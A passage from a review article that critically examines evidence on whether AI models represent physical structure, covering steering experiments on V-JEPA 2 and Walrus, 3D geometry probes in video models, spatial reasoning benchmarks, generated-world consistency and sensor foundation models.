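Blocking local attention damaged both motion tasks but hardly affected the classification of still images. With three time steps blocked, accuracy at judging whether clips were possible fell almost to chance, while accuracy on direction mostly held up. The last condition had nearly the opposite effect. This is better evidence than the overlap measurements that the two tasks don't depend on each other. It doesn't show that the judgement concerns physics, because a probe that detects the seam would also need information from neighbouring moments.

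The second intervention, steering, alters the activity so that it represents something else. The team fitted a probe for direction, removed the dimensions it used, fitted another probe to what was left, and so on. They then changed the activity so that all the probes would read 90 degrees, whichever way the ball had moved. To check the result, they used a separate probe fitted to other videos. Its reading was 82.9 degrees from the target before steering, still over 50 degrees away after the team altered the dimensions of one to five probes, and 11.9 degrees away with 20 probes. Each probe uses two dimensions, so the successful version altered about 40.

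This shows fairly well where the network stores direction, but not that V-JEPA 2 uses it, because the team measured the effect of steering with a probe rather than with the model's own predictions. A test like the Othello one would feed the steered activity to V-JEPA 2's predictor and check whether it places the ball somewhere else in the following frames.

The same problem is worse in Alam's study, where Alam claims to steer a small VideoMAE's judgement of whether a clip is possible. The method adds the probe's weights to the model's activity and then reads the result with the same probe, so the score has to rise. The effect disappears when the change is made after layer 5, but this is expected because the probe reads layer 5 and later changes can't affect it.

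### Steering a model trained on simulations

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, did measure the effect on a model's own output. They used Walrus, the model that Polymathic AI trained on simulated fluids and other systems. They took simulations of two layers of fluid sliding past each other, some with vortices and some smooth, and recorded the activity in the last block of the network before its decoder. They averaged the activity for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while Walrus was forecasting:

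$$\Delta = \bar a_{\text{vortex}} - \bar a_{\text{smooth}}, \qquad a' = a + \alpha\,\Delta$$

A negative $\alpha$ smoothed out the vortices. This alone would be weak evidence, because Walrus predicts how each value changes, and the intervention might have stopped all change. But a positive $\alpha$ of about 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices in a flow that would have stayed smooth. With the same method, the team found a direction that makes fluids mix more or less, and one that speeds a simulation up or slows it down.

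The vortex direction also affected other systems. It strengthened the circulation in a fluid heated from below and added swirls to a gas, mostly along shock fronts, where real swirls tend to form. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid flow, drifting spots turned into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned something like a general notion of rotation.

They also ask whether the steered Walrus simulates a vortex or only adds the appearance of one to its output. The intervention comes just before the decoder, and the full version of $\Delta$ keeps the layout of the original flows, so it may partly insert an average vortex. With that version, a negative $\alpha$ inverted the pressure pattern, whereas removing a vortex should flatten it. Averaging out the layout gave more natural results but smaller vortices. When the starting flow was far from forming a vortex,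 creating one took such a large $\alpha$ that the velocity and pressure became unphysical. The team judged all of this from pictures of the flow. Checking whether the steered flows still conserve mass and momentum would be more convincing.

Joseph's team contrasts this with its own result, which needed dozens of dimensions for steering, and suggests that the training data and objective decide whether a model has compact physical variables. That is plausible, since Walrus learned from grids of velocity and pressure and V-JEPA 2 from pixels. But the tasks also differ in difficulty, because Fear's team only had to produce more or less of something, while Joseph's had to reach one exact angle for every ball.

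## Three-dimensional scenes

Unlike Walrus, a model that learns from video gets flat pictures of a three-dimensional world, so it has to recover distances and sizes before it can apply physics. Pictures alone don't contain all the information it needs.

### What a picture leaves open

A simple camera maps a point $X$ metres to the side of its axis and $Z$ metres in front of it to the image position

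$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

where $u$ is in pixels from the centre and $f$ is the focal length, also in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 1,000. A point 1 m to the side at a distance of 5 m lands on pixel 200. A point 2 m to the side at 10 m lands on pixel 200 too, as does every other point on that line of sight. One image therefore gives the direction of everything visible but leaves its distance open.

Moving the camera sideways by $b$ metres helps recover depth, because a point at depth $Z$ moves across the picture by $fb/Z$ pixels. For a shift of half a metre, the point at 5 m moves 100 pixels and the point at 10 m moves 50. This works only for things that stay still, because a car that keeps pace with the camera doesn't shift at all and looks infinitely far away.

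Even many views don't determine the overall scale. If $X$, $Z$ and $b$ all double, both formulas give the same pixels. A film of a house would be identical to a film of a perfect half-size model shot with half the camera movement. With enough views, a program can usually work out the focal length of an uncalibrated camera, but not the size of the scene.

To estimate distances in metres, a model needs some knowledge of the world, such as the usual height of a door. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a door that is 2 m tall and fills 400 pixels must be 1,000 × 2 / 400 = 5 m away. If the door is actually 2.2 m tall, this method places everything in the room about 9 per cent too close. A falling object can also set the scale, because an object dropped on Earth falls 2 m in 0.64 seconds. A model can get the shape of a scene from motion, but it needs this other knowledge to get the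 size, so it may be good at one and bad at the other.

### Geometry inside frozen video models

Researchers first looked for 3D information in image models. In 2024, Mohamed El Banani and colleagues trained small readouts on the features of frozen image encoders. The features of the best encoders, such as Meta's DINOv2, contained a lot of information about the depth and orientation of visible surfaces. But the encoders' features for the same point on an object matched well only across small changes in viewpoint.

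Huang, Li and colleagues ran a more direct test on video models in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (December 2025). They gave real videos to frozen models and recorded the internal activity for four frames of each video. For the generators, they added some noise to the clip and recorded the activity during one noise-removal step. They then trained a four-layer transformer to predict, from this activity, each visible pixel's 3D position relative to the first camera position, each pixel's depth, and the camera's movement between frames.

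The comparison models were DINOv2 and Fast3R. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the readout has to infer how the frames fit together. Fast3R was trained on 3D data to predict positions from several images. The videos came from CO3Dv2, in which a camera circles a single object, and DL3DV, which has large, cluttered scenes.

| Model | What it learned from | Position error, objects | Position error, scenes | Camera score, scenes |
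|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Still images | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | Video | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | Video | 0.485 | 1.748 | 0.486 |
| Aether | Video, then 3D data | 0.501 | 1.566 | 0.527 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Video | 0.391 | 1.306 | 0.607 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | Video | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 3D data | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.637 |

The camera score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the estimated camera movements are close to the true ones. Wan's position error was about 8 per cent higher than Fast3R's on objects and 24 per cent lower on scenes. Wan also beat Fast3R on the other measures for scenes, although its makers trained it only to generate 2D video.

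The comparison on objects favours Fast3R, which had CO3Dv2 in its training data but had not seen the scenes in DL3DV. On both datasets, the team applied its own readout to Fast3R's activations instead of using Fast3R's predictions, so the results measure how much geometry the readout can recover from each network. They don't show that a video generator reconstructs scenes better than a specialist model does.

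Comparing DINOv2 with the video models shows that video training helps a model combine what separate frames show. DINOv2's depth error on objects was 0.209, slightly better than V-JEPA's 0.214 and CogVideoX's 0.231, but it was much worse than both at putting the four frames into one common space. Training on 3D data made less difference than one might expect. Aether, a version of CogVideoX with extra 3D training, was better on scenes but slightly worse on objects. More parameters helped Wan, whose error fell by 23 per cent between the 1.3-billion and 14-billion versions, but a larger CogVideoX did no better than a smaller one.

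A four-layer transformer is much more powerful than a linear probe and could work out some of the geometry itself. The DINOv2 result suggests how much, because that readout had the same 3D training and its error on scenes was still 2.7 times Wan's. When Huang and colleagues halved the width of the readout, all the errors grew but their order stayed the same. So Wan's activity almost certainly contains much more geometry than an image model's, even if the readout works out part of it. These results don't show whether Wan uses that geometry to draw the next frame.

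No model in the table could have beaten VGGT, a leading network trained directly on 3D data, because the researchers used the released VGGT, with every frame of each video as input, to produce the correct answers for the whole test. In a separate experiment, they trained VGGT's design from scratch on only the two small datasets. Its position error on scenes was 2.751, but it fell to 1.034 when they replaced the usual image encoder with features from a frozen copy of Wan. The version with Wan typically needed less than a tenth of the 3D data to match the original design. This is good evidence that a network can learn things about 3D structure from video that it would otherwise have to learn from scarce 3D measurements.

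All of these scores ignore overall scale, because the team rescaled each scene before measuring the error. A model that predicted a house to be the size of a doll's house would score no worse.

### Questions about distance, direction and route

Vision-language models have to answer in words, and often in metres. VSI-Bench, the most widely used test, has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor spaces. Four of its eight question types need a number. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* lists these scores for two models from 2025, and is a 2026 paper on how well such skills carry over:

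| Question type | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| Size of the room | 55.5 | 51.7 |
| Number of objects | 52.4 | 48.2 |
| Distance in metres | 36.6 | 35.6 |
| Which object is closer | 49.9 | 58.9 |
| Direction of an object | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| Route through the room | 33.0 | 46.8 |
| Order in which objects appear | 49.8 | 66.7 |
| Average | 49.1 | 52.7 |

Both models did best on questions about object size, which a model can often answer without measuring anything, because objects of the same kind, such as chairs or refrigerators, are usually about the same size. The distance between a particular chair and a particular refrigerator has no typical value, and both scored only about half as high on distance questions. The gap was even larger for the older GPT-4o, which scored 43.8 on object size and 5.3 on distance.

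Small models with special training do better than these general ones. *SpatialDuet* (2026) combines two models with 3 and 4 billion weights and scores 64.07, and it cites scores of up to 67.5 for larger fine-tuned models. Some of these gains may come from practice on the format of the questions. In its comparison on a related test, CV-Bench, *SpatialDuet* excludes a model that scored 91.2 per cent because that model had trained on questions built from similar templates.

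Newer models have improved a lot on relations between objects but much less on metric distance. In November 2026, *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) reported results on 500 questions from 20 scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 91.6 per cent of the questions about depth, 97.6 per cent about height and 92.8 per cent about relative position, but only 27.4 per cent about distance. The much older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest distance score of any model, at 33.3 per cent. Answers had to be within 10 per cent or 10 cm of the truth, whichever was looser. That is a strict tolerance, and without a human score it is hard to say how bad 27 per cent is. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) found a similar gap for the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, which correctly answered 87.8 per cent of distance questions when they were multiple choice but 47.7 per cent when it had to give a number. Some of that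 gap would appear in any test, because guessing is more likely to succeed in multiple choice.

People also have trouble with exact distances. *FlowBench* (November 2026) tests whether models and people can reason about a scene after an imagined change. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, people were right 87.2 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2 per cent. On questions with a threshold in centimetres, people fell to 71.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra to 85.6 per cent. Two participants complained that judging centimetres from one image felt unnatural. These results are for real photographs, but on simulated scenes people did better than every unmodified model. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so small differences between their scores mean little.

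Models do far worse than people when they have to turn a scene in their heads, so to speak. In the October 2026 test *Same Space or Not* (2026), a model gets four images of one place and has to find the one that contradicts the others, for example because two objects have swapped places or one has turned. Ten people were right 83.3 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra Pro was right 39.7 per cent of the time, and its score depended heavily on the kind of change:

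- Objects that swapped places: 92.1 per cent
- An object that moved: 27.2 per cent
- An object that rotated: 7.2 per cent

The best model on rotation, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 9.5 per cent, against 76 per cent for people. Random guessing among the four images would give 25 per cent, so the models were systematically choosing the wrong image. A model can notice a swap without working out any angles, because a swap changes which objects stand next to each other. A rotated chair looks ordinary in every picture, and a model can detect the error only by comparing the chair's direction with the camera positions.

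A separate comparison, in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the three rounds that both models completed, GPT-6 Astra averaged 50.0 per cent on judging which way an object faces, against 72.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. The gap varied by almost 10 points between rounds, and Astra averaged 56.7 per cent over all five of its rounds.

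Models have an advantage on some tasks that strain human memory. *KilometerVision* (September 2026) uses long videos that cover large areas. People beat the models on every task except recognising that the camera had returned to a place it had already passed, where two of the models did better. People often missed these returns. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed at chance when given blank frames, so models couldn't have guessed the answers from the questions alone.

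### Returning to a place in a generated world

A generated world offers another test of 3D knowledge, because a user can turn away from a building and check whether it is the same when they come back. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) wrote for Google DeepMind that the system's worlds stay "largely consistent for several minutes", with a visual memory of about one minute, and that this consistency emerged without any explicit 3D representation. TechSpot reported that Google put the figure at around a minute at a developers' conference in 2026. The figure for Genie 4 is two minutes.

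These are the company's own statements, and Google doesn't say what it counts as consistent. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 can still produce visual inconsistencies in longer sessions. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects examples that viewers found in Google's demonstration clips, including a castle tower that changed from square to round within about 11 seconds and a motorcyclist who acquired a helmet. A few errors that viewers happened to notice can't give a failure rate, but they did appear in clips that Google had chosen and shortened itself.

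World Labs avoids the problem in its system Marble, which outputs a fixed scene, for example as a cloud of small coloured blobs with set positions in space. A place looks the same when the viewer returns because the program draws the same blobs again. This is useful for games, but it is little evidence of what the network has learned, since the consistency comes from the stored scene. The independent tests below don't include World Labs.

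*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) is the only one of these tests to include Genie 3. It compared eight models on four camera movements that return to something shown earlier. In two, the camera only rotates and ends on a view it has already shown. In the third, it moves forward and then turns round to look back. In the fourth, it moves to one side with an object out of sight and then turns towards it. The last two are harder to pass by storing old frames, because the camera ends in a new position and no old frame shows the right view.

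Si and colleagues also separated memory from other faults. A model that steers badly ends up in the wrong place, so its picture will differ from the original even if its memory of the place is perfect. In one version of the test, six open models therefore started from the same recorded video of a rendered scene and generated only the last short turn. In the other, each model generated the whole trip from a single image, and Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the first frame with the frame on return. New viewpoints were generally harder than old ones, and the models' strengths and weaknesses looked quite different in the two versions.

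Genie 3 was tested only on the full trips, with 15 for each kind of return. These trips are a rough test of returns from a new position, because the judge never receives the correct view. After moving forward and turning round, the camera sees the backs of things it has passed and the area behind its starting point. The first frame did not show these, so a judge that has only that frame and the later one has little to compare.

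*WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) tested longer sessions, in which an AI agent steered the camera through worlds from ten public models for up to three minutes. It covered more than 1,600 runs. A program estimated the camera's path from the generated frames and found places the camera had visited more than once, at least eight seconds apart. A vision-language model then compared the views. When the camera simply left and came back, the place often kept its rough shape while its textures changed. When the camera came back from another direction, the models often produced a completely different scene.

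Only 8.5 to 26.8 per cent of these runs, depending on the model, lasted more than a minute. The method probably also misses some of the worst failures, because the program that estimates the camera's path has to recognise the surroundings and may not detect a return to a place that has changed entirely. Newer models generally lost quality more slowly. On a ten-point scale for the content of single frames, LingBot-World v2 declined the slowest, at about one point per minute, while the fastest decline was more than five.

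Video world models remember how a place looked better than they remember what has happened there. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) tested 23 of them on objects that change while the camera moves. The models did worst on objects that changed state without moving, such as a lamp being switched on. When the camera came back, the object was often in the wrong state or missing, although the room behind it was still sharp. All 23 models had this weakness. A game engine would store whether the lamp is on as a single value, whereas these models have to recover it from earlier frames.

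Limited motion can also inflate consistency scores, much as frozen clips do well on Physics-IQ. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) warns that a slow camera can raise similarity scores even if the model has no memory, because a view that has hardly changed is easy to reproduce.

### Why geometry inside a network doesn't guarantee a right answer

Video generators encode a lot of geometric information, but vision-language models, which are different networks trained differently, get rotations and distances wrong. *Generation Models Know Space* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "spatial blindness" and attributes it partly to the training objective. The loss for predicting the next word treats "left" in place of "right" like any other wrong word and doesn't measure how far off an answer is in space. A video generator's loss does rise when it gets the geometry wrong, because many pixels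 end up in the wrong place.

They addressed this by adding geometric information from Wan to the vision-language model. They ran each video through a frozen version of Wan with 1.3 billion weights, took the activations from a middle layer, and mixed them with the output of the vision-language model's own image encoder. A small trained gate set how much of each source to use for each image patch.

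The average score on VSI-Bench rose from 48.9 to 50.5. The detailed results fit the problem of scale fairly well, since scores on which object is closer rose from 39.7 to 45.1, while scores on distance in metres fell from 37.0 to 35.9. Wan may well represent the shape of a room but not its size, or the language model may be unable to work out the size from the shape. The score for finding an object from a description rose more than the VSI-Bench average, from 51.7 to 56.2 per cent.

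That larger gain is weaker evidence for the paper's thesis than it looks, because Wu and colleagues also improved the score with other networks in Wan's place. On the same task, V-JEPA 2 reached 54.9 per cent, the image encoder DINOv3 54.2 and VGGT 55.3. A small network that only compresses pictures for an image generator reached 55.1. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from adding almost any second description of the picture. With Wan's activity alone, the score fell to 48.3, below the starting point, and the model's descriptions of objects became much worse. Wan apparently holds information about where things are, but no information about what they are that the language model could use.

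Giving a language model the geometry has a much bigger effect. *RieMind* (2026) connects GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, to tools that supply the scene's measurements. It averages 89.5 on the VSI-Bench questions that don't depend on the order of events, compared with 73.6 for the best previous system. The paper calls its score close to an upper limit, because the setup tests only reasoning and not extracting measurements from video. FlipTest found much the same when Gemini measured the picture with code. For rooms, too, most errors seem to arise before the reasoning starts.

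This can't explain why a generator forgets a castle. In Huang's experiment, the network received real video containing all the views it needed, and the readout only had to extract their geometry. In a generated world, earlier views are useful only if the system still has them and can match them to a new camera position. A network could do the first task very well and fail at the second for lack of memory. Researchers could check by running the same readout on a generated world while the camera returns to a place. If the network's activity still contains the old layout when the picture shows a new one, the model has kept the information and isn't using it.

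## Sensor readings: radio, vibration, motion and body signals

A picture leaves the size of a scene open, but most other sensors report a number in a known unit. The accelerometer in a phone, for example, measures acceleration in metres per second squared, many times a second. In the simplest case, each reading is

$$m_k = a\,q(k/f) + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the $k$-th reading, $q$ is the physical quantity that caused it, $f$ is the sampling rate (readings per second) and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. The gain $a$ and the offset $b$ depend on the sensor. A network often receives only the list of readings, without the unit or the sampling rate.

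A change of sensor can therefore look like a change in the activity being measured. Someone who takes two steps a second produces a peak every 25 readings on a sensor that takes 50 readings a second, but every 50 readings on one that takes 100. A network trained only on data from the slower sensor could mistake the second recording for someone taking one step a second.

Understanding a signal would include several abilities. For example, a model that understood the readings from a thermometer on an electric motor's bearing could work out that friction was heating the bearing, predict the temperature a minute later, and give the same answers after an engineer switched to a thermometer that reads in Fahrenheit. It could also tell a broken thermometer from a hot bearing. If the reading jumps from 60 to 140 °C within a second while the vibration stays the same, a wire has probably come loose,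 because the metal can't heat up that fast. If the reading climbs over ten minutes as the vibration grows, the bearing is probably failing.

Accurate prediction alone is weak evidence that a model understands the physical world, because many sensor signals are repetitive. Repeating the last reading predicts a slowly changing temperature well, and repeating yesterday's values works fairly well for a city's electricity use. A model has to beat simple rules like these before its score means much.

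A foundation model for sensor data also has to work in new conditions. *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 132 papers on using sensors to recognise what people are doing. The same activity gives different signals depending on the person's body and clothes, the device and where they wear it, and one person's signals drift as they tire or the sensor slips. Bian, Liu and colleagues therefore expect a foundation model to keep working across users, devices and datasets with few or no new examples, and to tolerate different sampling rates and missing channels.

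### A network trained only on radio

In *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence*, Botero, Olney and colleagues (2026) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, trained a network with 2 million weights only on radio transmissions. They then tested it on speech, music, earthquakes, text, images and video. They hypothesise that signals from different domains differ mainly by changes in time, frequency, strength or phase, so a network that learns how these changes work in radio can use that knowledge elsewhere.

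The network processes each signal both as readings over time and as a mix of frequencies. It learns to give similar descriptions to recordings from the same transmitter, and to predict how a description changes when the signal is shifted in time or frequency. Botero and colleagues then froze the network and used labelled examples to fit a linear classifier for each of 15 tasks. To feed in an image, they unrolled it into a single line of pixels.

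The classifier's first choice was right 84.5 per cent of the time on eight tasks that the team counts as physical, and 70.0 per cent on seven that depend at least partly on meaning. The team concludes that the network learned physical structure but not meaning. The table compares the network with three alternatives on ten of the tasks. The untrained network has the same design but random weights. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, so sound, radio and earthquake data were converted into pictures of the frequencies present at each moment. The sound statistics are 26 numbers, the average and spread of 13 measures that engineers have long used to describe speech.

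| Task (number of options) | Untrained network (%) | Trained on radio (%) | CLIP (%) | Sound statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical* | | | | |
| Method of encoding data in a radio signal (8) | 57.8 | 95.5 | 97.0 | |
| Which radio transmitter (4) | 67.9 | 87.6 | 55.0 | |
| Which speaker (50) | 60.5 | 90.1 | 97.8 | 93.8 |
| Family of musical instrument (4) | 91.6 | 91.7 | 99.1 | 90.6 |
| Nearby earthquake, distant earthquake or noise (3) | 85.4 | 89.0 | 93.0 | |
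| *Meaning or mixed* | | | | |
| Which language (29) | 49.9 | 69.8 | 87.3 | 69.7 |
| Which instrument (14) | 74.8 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| Genre of music (10) | 47.1 | 64.1 | 82.1 | 62.5 |
| Subject of a scientific paper (9) | 24.2 | 36.9 | | |
| Handwritten digit (10) | 91.8 | 79.2 | 98.6 | |

The comparison with the untrained network weakens the team's conclusion. Two of the eight physical tasks use radio, the kind of signal the network trained on. Training raised the average on the other six from 74.7 to 82.1 per cent, and on the tasks involving meaning from 64.0 to 70.0. Radio training therefore helped about equally with both, and most of the gap between the physical tasks' average of 84.5 and the meaning tasks' 70.0 has other causes. One is that the physical tasks have fewer options, so random guessing would average about 26 per cent on them and 15 per cent on the tasks involving meaning.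 Training made the network worse on handwritten digits.

The simple statistics also did about as well as the network on sound. They were better at identifying speakers and individual instruments, and within two points of the network on the other three tasks. CLIP leads by only 3.2 points across all eight physical tasks, but by about nine without the two radio tasks. However, CLIP has 76 times as many weights.

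The best evidence of transfer is the rise from 60.5 to 90.1 per cent on speakers. A transmitter has small hardware flaws that mark its signal, much as a person's throat and mouth mark their voice, so learning to separate transmitters may well have taught the network to detect features that identify a source. Botero and colleagues leave for later the tests that would isolate each part of the design, so it is hard to tell how much the built-in signal processing contributed.

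The evidence on new equipment is mixed. In the encoding task, accuracy was still 95.5 per cent on signals recorded on a different day from a radio that was not in the training data. The transmitter task is less convincing. Botero and colleagues present its 5G signals as an unseen protocol but also list 5G among the protocols in their training data. The test set also contains Wi-Fi and 4G, so the score of 87.6 per cent is not for 5G alone.

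### Archetype AI's universal sensor model

Archetype AI, a company founded by former Google employees, makes a broader claim for its model Newton. In *A Phenomenological AI Foundation Model for Physical Signals*, Lien, Galindez Olascoaga and colleagues (2024), who all worked at the company, reported that one network could forecast physical processes absent from its training data. They trained the network on 0.59 billion readings from 41 public datasets to reconstruct each signal's past and predict its future.

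In one test, a 10-pound weight bounced on a steel spring while an accelerometer took 208 readings a second. The network received 4.9 seconds of the recording and predicted the next 0.6. The paper gives the spring's stiffness $k$ and the mass $m$, so the rate of bouncing is

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{333\ \text{N/m}}{4.54\ \text{kg}}} \approx 1.4 \text{ per second}$$

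The network therefore received six or seven full bounces and had to predict less than one more. Once the motion had settled, copying the last bounce would also give a good forecast, but Lien and colleagues don't compare the network with that rule or any other method. They also tested the network on an electric current that a temperature difference produced in a semiconductor. Most forecasts were close, but some missed the pattern, and the team suspects that the training data had biased the network toward repeating patterns.

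Lien's team tested the network on five public records, including electricity use in Turkey and Portugal, the oil temperature of a transformer, and German weather. Without training on any of these records, the network had on average 23 per cent less forecasting error than the same network trained only on the record being forecast. This shows a benefit from broad training, but the comparison doesn't include older forecasting methods or a rule that repeats the previous day.

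The electricity tests also differ less from the training data than the paper suggests. According to its list of datasets, about 63 per cent of the training readings come from energy records, such as those from wind farms and London's smart meters. Another 28 per cent come from transport, including counts of taxi rides and pedestrians, and 9 per cent from climate records.

The network rescales its input to run from 0 to 1 and cuts it into pieces with a fixed number of readings, whatever the sampling rate. The input therefore doesn't show whether a curve measures volts or degrees, or whether it lasted a second or a year. This probably helps the network continue many kinds of curve, but it can't identify a curve's cause from the shape alone. Lien and colleagues report that the sampling rate notably affected performance, and they leave unusual events and differences between sensors for future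 work.

Archetype AI's later material makes stronger claims without test results. In June 2026, the company launched five products built on Newton, saying that one can detect rare faults from a handful of examples and another can find unknown kinds of failure. Both tasks require a model to tell a faulty sensor from a faulty machine, but the announcement gives no error rates. In a notice for a company event, *The Newton World Model*, the company also says that a single global AI model hasn't solved the problem, because every machine is unique. It now favours models that adapt to each machine, a retreat from the 2024 idea that one fixed network could serve them all.

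### Linking signals to words

A model that only predicts how a sensor signal continues can't identify what caused it. In *SensorLM*, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues at Google (2025) tried to solve this by training a model on sensor data paired with descriptions. The data covered 59.7 million hours from about 103,000 people who wore a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch.

The watches measure pulse, movement, skin temperature, skin conductance and air pressure 6 to 200 times a second. Storing every reading would take too much space and battery, so the team used 26 summary values for each minute, including heart rate and step count. One day becomes a table of 26 rows and 1,440 columns.

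Such data come without captions, so a program wrote them in three styles. Statistical captions give averages and extremes, and structural captions describe trends and spikes. Semantic captions report activities, sleep and moods logged by the person or the watch, such as a bike ride from minute 1121 to minute 1133. SensorLM learned to match each day's table to its caption and to generate captions from the tables. To recognise an activity without further training, it compares a day's data with sentences such as "Run was detected" and picks the closest match.

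On 20 activities, SensorLM had an AUROC of 0.84, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random example of an activity above a random example of something else. Averaged over the activities, SensorLM identified the correct one 31 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

The test compared SensorLM only with two general language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3, which received the data as a downsampled table and scored close to chance. Their poor results make it hard to judge how good SensorLM is. A simple rule based on heart rate and steps would be a better comparison. When SensorLM had to distinguish exercise that covers distance, such as running, from exercise on the spot, such as yoga, its average accuracy was 58 per cent, where guessing gives 50, even though step count is one of its inputs. The task is harder than it sounds because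 the model has to find the exercise within a whole day that also includes ordinary walking, but a step-counting rule might do as well.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on 20 activities and tested it on others. It did best on activities similar to one from training, such as snowboarding, which resembles skiing. They take this as a sign that it learned broader concepts instead of memorising. But it may have relied on air pressure and skin temperature, since both sports involve repeated trips up and down a mountain in the cold. Using those cues would be sensible, but they would help only when a new activity closely resembles one from training.

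The tests give little evidence of how well SensorLM would work with new devices. Zhang and colleagues tested how well it matched data to captions for 975 people who were not in the training data, and it picked the right caption from 5,000 candidates 98.2 per cent of the time. But those people wore the same kinds of watch as the people in the training data, and the same program generated their captions. Minute-by-minute summaries hide differences in sampling rate, so SensorLM might work with another watch that calculates the same 26 values. A chest strap or a phone in a pocket would be a much harder test, and the team acknowledges that it evaluated only specific devices.

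### Language models and raw numbers

Other researchers skip the special training and give sensor readings straight to a language model. In an early example, *Penetrative AI* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 on phone data and heart recordings.

For the phone data, software first reduced the readings to short phrases, such as the step rate and the number of satellites in view. GPT-4 always identified correctly whether the person was moving, but the phone's step counter had already provided most of that information. GPT-4 contributed more when it inferred from the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks that the user was probably in a Hong Kong shopping centre.

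The heart test used raw numbers. The model received 360 readings covering five seconds and had to find the tall peaks that mark heartbeats. The table gives the average error in beats per minute:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Best of five standard heartbeat detectors | 3.60 |
| Worst of the five | 9.24 |
| GPT-4 with a description of the peaks | 81.84 |
| GPT-4 with a step-by-step procedure | 92.40 |
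| GPT-4 with the procedure and one worked example | 1.56 |
| GPT-4 with the procedure and two worked examples | 4.80 |

Missing one beat in a five-second recording changes the estimate by 12 beats per minute, so an error of 1.56 means roughly one missed beat in every eight recordings. This is more accurate than the standard detectors on these short recordings. But the researchers had written the procedure themselves, and adding a second example tripled the error. A method that can recognize a heartbeat shouldn't depend so much on the prompt.

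*HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on 110 tasks with 20 kinds of health signal, from daily step totals to sound sampled 48,000 times a second. Each model could write Python code to analyse the files, so it didn't have to take in a million numbers as text. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.69 out of 1, against 0.61 for a naive baseline, and two models scored below the baseline.

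The narrow gap is partly misleading, because the baseline had a perfect score on calculating statistics and extracting standard features, presumably because ordinary software does both. On the remaining types of task, Gemini was usually well ahead of the baseline but far behind specialised models:

| Task | Naive baseline | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find when an event happened | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
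| Classify the body's state, such as a stage of sleep | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Infer a person's condition, such as Parkinson's disease | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Fill in missing readings | 0.68 | 0.85 | |
| Forecast the signal | 0.59 | 0.70 | |
| Put recordings in the right order | 0.45 | 0.70 | |
| Judge a trend over several visits | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

Li and colleagues took the specialised scores for 32 of the tasks from published work, so the columns aren't exactly comparable, but the differences are too large for that to matter much. In FlipTest, by contrast, elementary physics gave the answer once Gemini had measured the picture with code. No such simple rule connects the sound of a voice to Parkinson's disease, and a model that can do the calculations still has to identify which features of the signal matter.

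Scores also fell with longer recordings and higher sampling rates. But signals with high sampling rates come from different parts of the body and belong to different tasks, so the drop doesn't clearly show whether the models cope with a changed sensor. A cleaner test would give a model the same recording at two sampling rates and check whether its answer changes.

More elaborate tools don't necessarily help either. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for wearable-device data, tested Gemini models on predicting 32 health outcomes. The models received weekly statistics as text, pictures of the readings, or tools and three similar examples. The version with tools did not come first on any task and had the worst average rank of all the methods, but it ran on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same model with pictures did not come first on any task either.

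## Weather models: forecasts in daily use and tests on unseen extremes

Weather models are tested more strictly than most sensor models. Thousands of instruments show within days whether a forecast was right, and a network has to beat more than a rule that repeats yesterday's readings. The main comparison is with physics-based models, which calculate future weather from equations for motion, heat and moisture. Networks trained on past weather are now more accurate on average than the best physics-based models up to about ten days ahead, and they run thousands of times faster. But these averages mostly reflect ordinary days, so they are a poor measure of how a network handles weather more extreme than any in its training data.

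### Physics in the training data

Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To make it, ECMWF ran a physics-based model a few hours ahead, compared the result with measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations, and adjusted the model's state to fit them better. It then started the next short run from the adjusted state. Repeating this over decades of old measurements gave a complete record on a grid of about 28 km. The physics-based model filled the gaps where nobody had measured anything, as over much of the open ocean.

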